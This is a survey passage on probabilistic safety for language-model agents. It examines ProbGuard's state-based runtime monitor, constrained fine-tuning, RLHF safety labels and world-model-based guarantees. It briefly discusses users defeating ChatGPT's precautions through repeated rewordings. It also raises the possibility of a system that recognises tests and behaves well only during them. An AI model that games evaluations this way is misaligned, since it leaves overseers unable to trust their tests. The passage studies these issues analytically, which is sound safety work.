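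Requirements can be specified when the setting is narrow, as in *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), which monitors a household agent that runs on the language model gpt-4o-mini in a simulator. Experts choose a few yes/no conditions, such as whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen and whether it has been away for too long. Each combination of answers is a state, and the experts mark some states as unsafe. ProbGuard then uses recorded runs to estimate the probabilities of transitions between states. For example, 31 of 184 transitions from "stove off, agent in the kitchen" led to "stove on", an estimated probability of 16.85%. ProbGuard uses these estimates to compute the probability of never reaching an unsafe state. When this falls below a threshold, it either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

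| Intervention | Threshold for staying safe | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% |
| Stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| Warn | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% |

So a language-model agent can have a state space with useful labels, at least where a simulator reports facts such as whether the stove is on. The table also shows the old conflict between safety and liveness. Under the strictest stopping rule, about 87% of tasks ended safely but were not completed. Warnings left the agent far more useful, but it can ignore them, and 14% of outcomes were unsafe, more than the 10% that a threshold of 0.9 suggests.

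The probabilities are rough estimates. Wang and Wei learned each model from 30 recorded runs, but certifying the household models to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. Even an error of 0.1 would be too large to check a permitted risk of 0.05. They also add 1 to the count of every transition that the experts consider possible, so that none of these gets a probability of 0. In a state with 184 recorded departures and three possible successors, a transition that never occurred gets a probability of 1/187, or about 0.5%. With 30 departures, it gets 3%. The estimate for a rare event therefore depends on the amount of data and hardly at all on the actual risk.

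The tests of ProbGuard also included simulated driving, with a conventional driving system instead of a language model. A threshold of 0.3 caused no false alarms, but the warning came only 0.34 seconds before the violation in one of the seven scenarios and 0.01 seconds before it in another. At 0.5, the monitor raised an alarm on 75% of the safe runs, and at 0.7 on all of them.

Wang and Wei acknowledge that more data would not fix a poor choice of states. Suppose two agents are in the kitchen with the stove on, and one has just read a message asking it to collect a parcel from the porch. The conditions are the same for both, so ProbGuard assigns them the same risk, even though the message could lead one agent to leave the stove unattended. For a language model, almost any sentence in the history could affect the risk in this way.

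Software agents are an intermediate case because their actions leave exact records. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, proposes requirements such as keeping the probability of accessing data without prior authentication below 0.01. A log records both authentication and access, so a small automaton like the one for the kitchen rule can label every run. ProbGuard is the only study on probabilistic safety in the survey's main collection, but the survey also mentions AgentGuard, which learns an MDP of an agent's behaviour while the agent runs. Such rules cover how an agent uses its tools, but an agent that authenticates properly and then misuses the data would still satisfy the authentication rule.

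### Probability limits in language-model training

Some researchers put the limit into the training of the language model itself. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a new task, may make the model more willing to answer harmful requests. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) starts from a set of requests paired with safe replies. For each pair, it measures the increase in the safe reply's negative log probability since before fine-tuning, written Δ. A positive Δ means the safe reply has become less likely. At most 5% of the pairs may have a Δ above 0.1. Of the directions that respect this limit, each training step follows the one closest to the ordinary training direction.

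They present this as an alternative to controlling the average, which can hide severe deterioration on a few requests. But counting pairs above a cut-off gives no useful gradient, so they instead limit the average of max(1 + 10 · (Δ − 0.1), 0), which simplifies to 10 · max(Δ, 0). The constraint in their main experiments is therefore still a limit on an average. The average deterioration, with improvements counted as 0, must be at most 0.005. This implies the 5% limit on the pairs, for the same reason that a limit on the expected number of unsafe steps implies a limit on risk, but it is much stricter. If every pair had a Δ of 0.05, none would exceed 0.1, yet the average would be ten times the permitted 0.005.

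The tolerated rate of 5% is easy to misread, because someone who heard only that figure would expect far fewer harmful replies than the models gave. In one test, half of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. The smallest model, Qwen-3.5-4B, gave harmful replies to 35.0% of 700 harmful requests before fine-tuning on a sentiment task, 54.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 34.0% with the constraint. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 78.6%, 91.0% and 77.6%. The method stopped fine-tuning from making the models worse, as it was designed to do.

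On school mathematics, Qwen-3.5-4B solved 63.3% of the problems after ordinary fine-tuning and 26.7% with the constraint, and none of the methods compared achieved both low harm and high accuracy. Low harm and high accuracy may conflict on this task, or a better method may achieve both. We can't use a linear program to determine which is true, because the state space is unknown.

Labels are also a problem. Many methods learn a cost for each reply from pairs in which people judged one reply safer than the other. Banerjee (2025) argues in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that such a cost is only relative and can mark a safe reply as unsafe. Even when both replies in a pair are harmless, one is still labeled less safe. Banerjee instead uses a classifier that labels each reply on its own, and human evaluators preferred the resulting model in about 60% of comparisons. This is some evidence that the replies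 are better, but it doesn't measure the classifier's error rate.

A guarantee may also bound a different probability from the one a reader expects. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) describes a method that trains a model under a learned cost limit and then tests its safety. The proof bounds the probability that the procedure returns a model that breaks the cost limit, not the probability that an accepted model gives a harmful reply. This bound corresponds to the confidence c in Bayesian model checking.

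Finally, the share of test requests that a model handles safely estimates its probability of behaving safely only for users whose requests resemble those in the test. Dalrymple and colleagues note that ChatGPT was evaluated for months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day. If a model refuses a harmful request 99% of the time, and each rewording is an independent attempt, a user who tries 300 versions has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

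### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple and colleagues conclude from such cases that testing alone can't give high confidence in advanced systems. A system might recognise a test and behave well only during it, in which case three million clean runs wouldn't show how it behaves outside tests. They want a guarantee with three parts: a *world model* that describes how the system's outputs affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* that defines which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* that proves a bound on the probability of breaking the specification in that model.

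The obvious objection is that the world is too complex to model. They give three replies:

- **The model can include its own uncertainty.** If it is wrong with a probability of at most ε per step, a policy that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. This is sound, but with ε = 0.001 and 1,000 steps the guarantee is only 37%. Someone also has to justify ε, which for small values is as hard as justifying a small risk.
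- **Dangerous AI implies good models.** A system that could reliably carry out a complicated plan against people would have to predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But such a model might exist only inside a network that nobody can inspect. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability when it comes to human behaviour. They suggest requiring safety for a whole set of possible behaviours, which makes the guarantee sturdier but can make it as pessimistic as treating noise as an opponent.
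- **Every safety method relies on assumptions about the world.** A world model at least writes them down, where others can challenge them. This is the most convincing of the three, and it applies equally to the delivery robot's labels and thresholds. It is an argument for stating the assumptions, though, and doesn't show that the resulting bound will be small enough to be useful.
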